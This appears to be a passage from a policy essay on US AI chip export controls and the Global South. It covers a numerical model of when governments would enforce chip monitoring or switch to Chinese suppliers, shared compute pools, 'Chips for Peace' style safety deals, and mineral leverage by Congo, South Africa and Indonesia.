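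Controls on chips may help safety even when that is not their purpose. An agreement to limit dangerous training would need officials who know where the chips are and who uses them. Indonesian operators who learn to check a customer's workload gain most of the skills a safety inspector would need. Such an agreement might also be easier to reach with fewer companies at the frontier.

These are good reasons to track chips and block diversion, but weaker reasons to exempt buyers by nationality. An American subsidiary can also rent chips to the wrong customer, though Washington can at least punish its parent company. None of these reasons justifies failing to tell Brazil why it is on the list. The controls may also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, over whom Washington has no influence.

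### American chips with monitoring, or Chinese chips without

The external incentives model, which weighs the value and credibility of a reward against its domestic cost, can show when a government would switch supplier. In an invented example, a government values American chips at 100 and Chinese chips at 60, because the Chinese chips are slower and have less mature software. Monitoring costs the government 20, in inspectors, lost Chinese customers and criticism at home. It has an 80 per cent chance of getting a licence, and buys Chinese chips if Washington refuses.

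If the government monitors honestly, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 20 = 72, which is more than the 60 from buying Chinese chips at once. It could instead take American chips and neglect the monitoring. Suppose Washington catches 80 per cent of governments that do this, and those caught lose their chips, fall back on Chinese ones and suffer a further penalty of 30. The expected value is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30), or about 47.

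| Situation | Chinese chips | American chips, monitoring enforced | American chips, monitoring neglected | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 72 | 47 | Enforces |
| Washington catches only 30 per cent | 60 | 72 | 75 | Neglects |
| Chance of a licence falls to 40 per cent | 60 | 56 | 54 | Buys Chinese |
| Chinese chips improve to 80 | 80 | 76 | 64 | Buys Chinese |
| Monitoring costs 45 because many customers are Chinese | 60 | 47 | 47 | Buys Chinese |

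The relevant reward is the gap in value between American and Chinese chips, which is only 40 in this example and shrinks as Chinese chips improve. The government in the starting case has a margin of 12, so Washington could add a safety requirement that lowered the government's payoff by up to 12 before it switched to Chinese chips. But a demand to invest in America or exclude Chinese companies would use the same margin and might leave no room for a safety requirement.

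Malaysia's request for importers' names resembles the second row, because a government cannot enforce a condition without knowing who has the chips. Washington could provide the names by sharing its records. Brazil looks closer to the third row. It had already decided in August to buy one American supercomputer and one Chinese one, for two billion reais in total, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). Uncertainty over the American licence makes the Chinese purchase look prudent.

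Governments have less choice than the table suggests. Chinese manufacturers may not have enough chips to export, since controls on chip-making equipment limit their output and Chinese buyers want most of it. In May 2025, American officials warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips, even outside the United States, might breach US law. The warning makes a Chinese supercomputer riskier for a state company that also buys American technology.

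### Shared computing power

Governments and companies in the Global South could reduce this dependence by pooling their resources. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which interested countries share chips, buildings and expertise. It cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports a hundred joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African scheme that charges for computing time in local currencies. Local pricing helps because a university in Lusaka that earns kwacha, for example, pays more for an American cloud service whenever the kwacha falls.

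The regional pools from the Bridgetown summit would give every country a basic level of computing power, and governments, companies and philanthropists would pay for them. Xinhua's account doesn't include a funding amount or a host country.

| Scheme | Money announced | Money spent or capacity delivered |
|---|---|---|
| UN global fund for AI capacity | $3 billion, proposed | None, because the fund does not exist |
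| Bridgetown regional pools | No figure | None |
| Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali in April 2025 | $60 billion, as a target | No public accounts show spending near that scale |
| Cassava, an African company building data centres with Nvidia chips | Up to $720 million for five countries | A first site in South Africa, planned for 3,000 chips |
| IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 | 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years | About 38,000 chips by the end of 2025. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for 2025–26, then cut its estimate to 8 billion |
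| Brazil's public supercomputers | 2 billion reais for two machines | The American machine needs a licence |

The biggest announcements have the least concrete backing, and the best results come from a national government with its own budget, India's. Its scheme rents chips to start-ups and researchers at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. Private companies own most of the chips, so the government did not have to build a data centre first. It spent far less than it had planned, but start-ups and researchers are using the chips.

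Shared pools would not enable poor countries to build the most advanced AI models. If a chip with its share of a server costs $40,000, the whole UN fund would buy 75,000 of them, fewer than one large company puts in a single cluster, with nothing left for electricity. But researchers need far fewer chips to adapt an existing model to Hausa or test a hospital system for errors. The pools would therefore suit AI testers, who might be trained much as the MED POL programme trained Mediterranean scientists to measure pollution.

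The export rules also apply to pools. If Brazil hosted a Latin American pool with Nvidia chips, it would need permission from the US government. Members would do better to put the pool in a country outside the list of five, or to buy from more than one supplier, as Brazil is trying to do.

### Trading benefits for safety

Some researchers would make access part of a safety agreement. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar arrangement. A Southern government would get something it wants, under a condition that now concerns safety.

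The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. That history is not encouraging, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Chips are even harder to limit to peaceful use, because one chip can run a crop forecast and a hacking tool on the same day.

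Suppliers could rent out computing time instead of sharing hardware, since they can watch for dangerous use and stop it at once. However, the ability to cut off access would also give the supplier power over the recipient's hospitals and tax office. Governments that saw Washington hold up the release of an American model in 2026 will want to know in advance when a supplier may cut them off. A workable agreement would probably have to list the grounds for cutting a country off, require notice, and let someone other than the supplier hear appeals, and no government has offered one with these terms.

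Under the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership, the Southern partners cut industrial tariffs on a timetable, while the EU's concessions on farm goods depended on later talks. This suggests checking which side has to deliver first in agreements on computing power. If Southern governments accept inspections now in exchange for computing power "as resources allow", they should expect to deliver before the other side does.

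### Minerals

Tunisia had bargaining power because Italy could not quickly replace its coastguard, and some African governments hope that minerals will give them similar power over AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt and much of its tantalum, which is used in capacitors on circuit boards. South Africa produces about 70 per cent of the world's platinum and most of its ruthenium, which is used in hard disks.

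Congo has shown that it can move the cobalt market. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled over the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries rather than chips. Chip makers need only tiny amounts of such metals, so they can stockpile years of supply and pay almost any price. Chinese companies own most of the large cobalt mines in Congo and refine most of the output, so Congolese officials control only the first step in the supply chain.

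Congo used its minerals to get help with a war. In December 2025 it signed a partnership that gave the United States preferential access to mining projects, alongside a US-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda. Getting that help was a sensible priority because rebels controlled two provincial capitals, but the deal gave Congo no say in chip policy.

South Africa got less. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 30 per cent tariff on most South African goods but protected its own supply of platinum and several other minerals by exempting them. A platinum embargo would have hurt South African miners at once, while American buyers could have turned to recycled metal, stockpiles and Russian mines.

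Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and has used export bans to make foreign companies build smelters there. But few of the world's computer chips depend on Indonesian nickel, and Juwita (2026), in *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, reports an official's complaint that other countries were using their control of key technologies as a weapon. Southern producers would have more influence if they set quotas together, since a buyer that loses Congolese tantalum now turns to Rwanda or Brazil. They have fought over these minerals more often than they have cooperated.

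### What the chip rules do to the predictions

The prediction about conditionality fits these cases fairly well. G42 gave up Huawei equipment for a large, near-term reward. Malaysia wrote a rule on re-exports while chips were still arriving freely, and by its own minister's account could not enforce it. Indonesia called for checks on customers eleven days after the licence requirement, once chips had begun to look scarce. The part of the prediction that says conditions must apply evenly to work looks too strong, because several governments moved to comply although American companies were exempt and China had received easier terms. Unequal treatment may do its damage more slowly, by sending buyers like Serpro to Huawei.

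The prediction about security, that suppliers would excuse useful partners as the EU excused Egypt, needs more correction. Singapore is one of Washington's closest partners in Asia and lets American warships use its port, yet it is on the list. Its usefulness did not exempt it when the suspected breach threatened the supplier's own security. Similarly, the EU held Tunisia to its economic conditions but dropped the political ones.

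The conditions that Washington leaves out fit the prediction better. The Saudi and Emirati deals did not make access to chips conditional on how the police use AI for surveillance, and none of the American measures includes a safety test that a partner could fail. If American officials added one and an Emirati data centre failed it, they would have to decide whether to cut off a government that has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.
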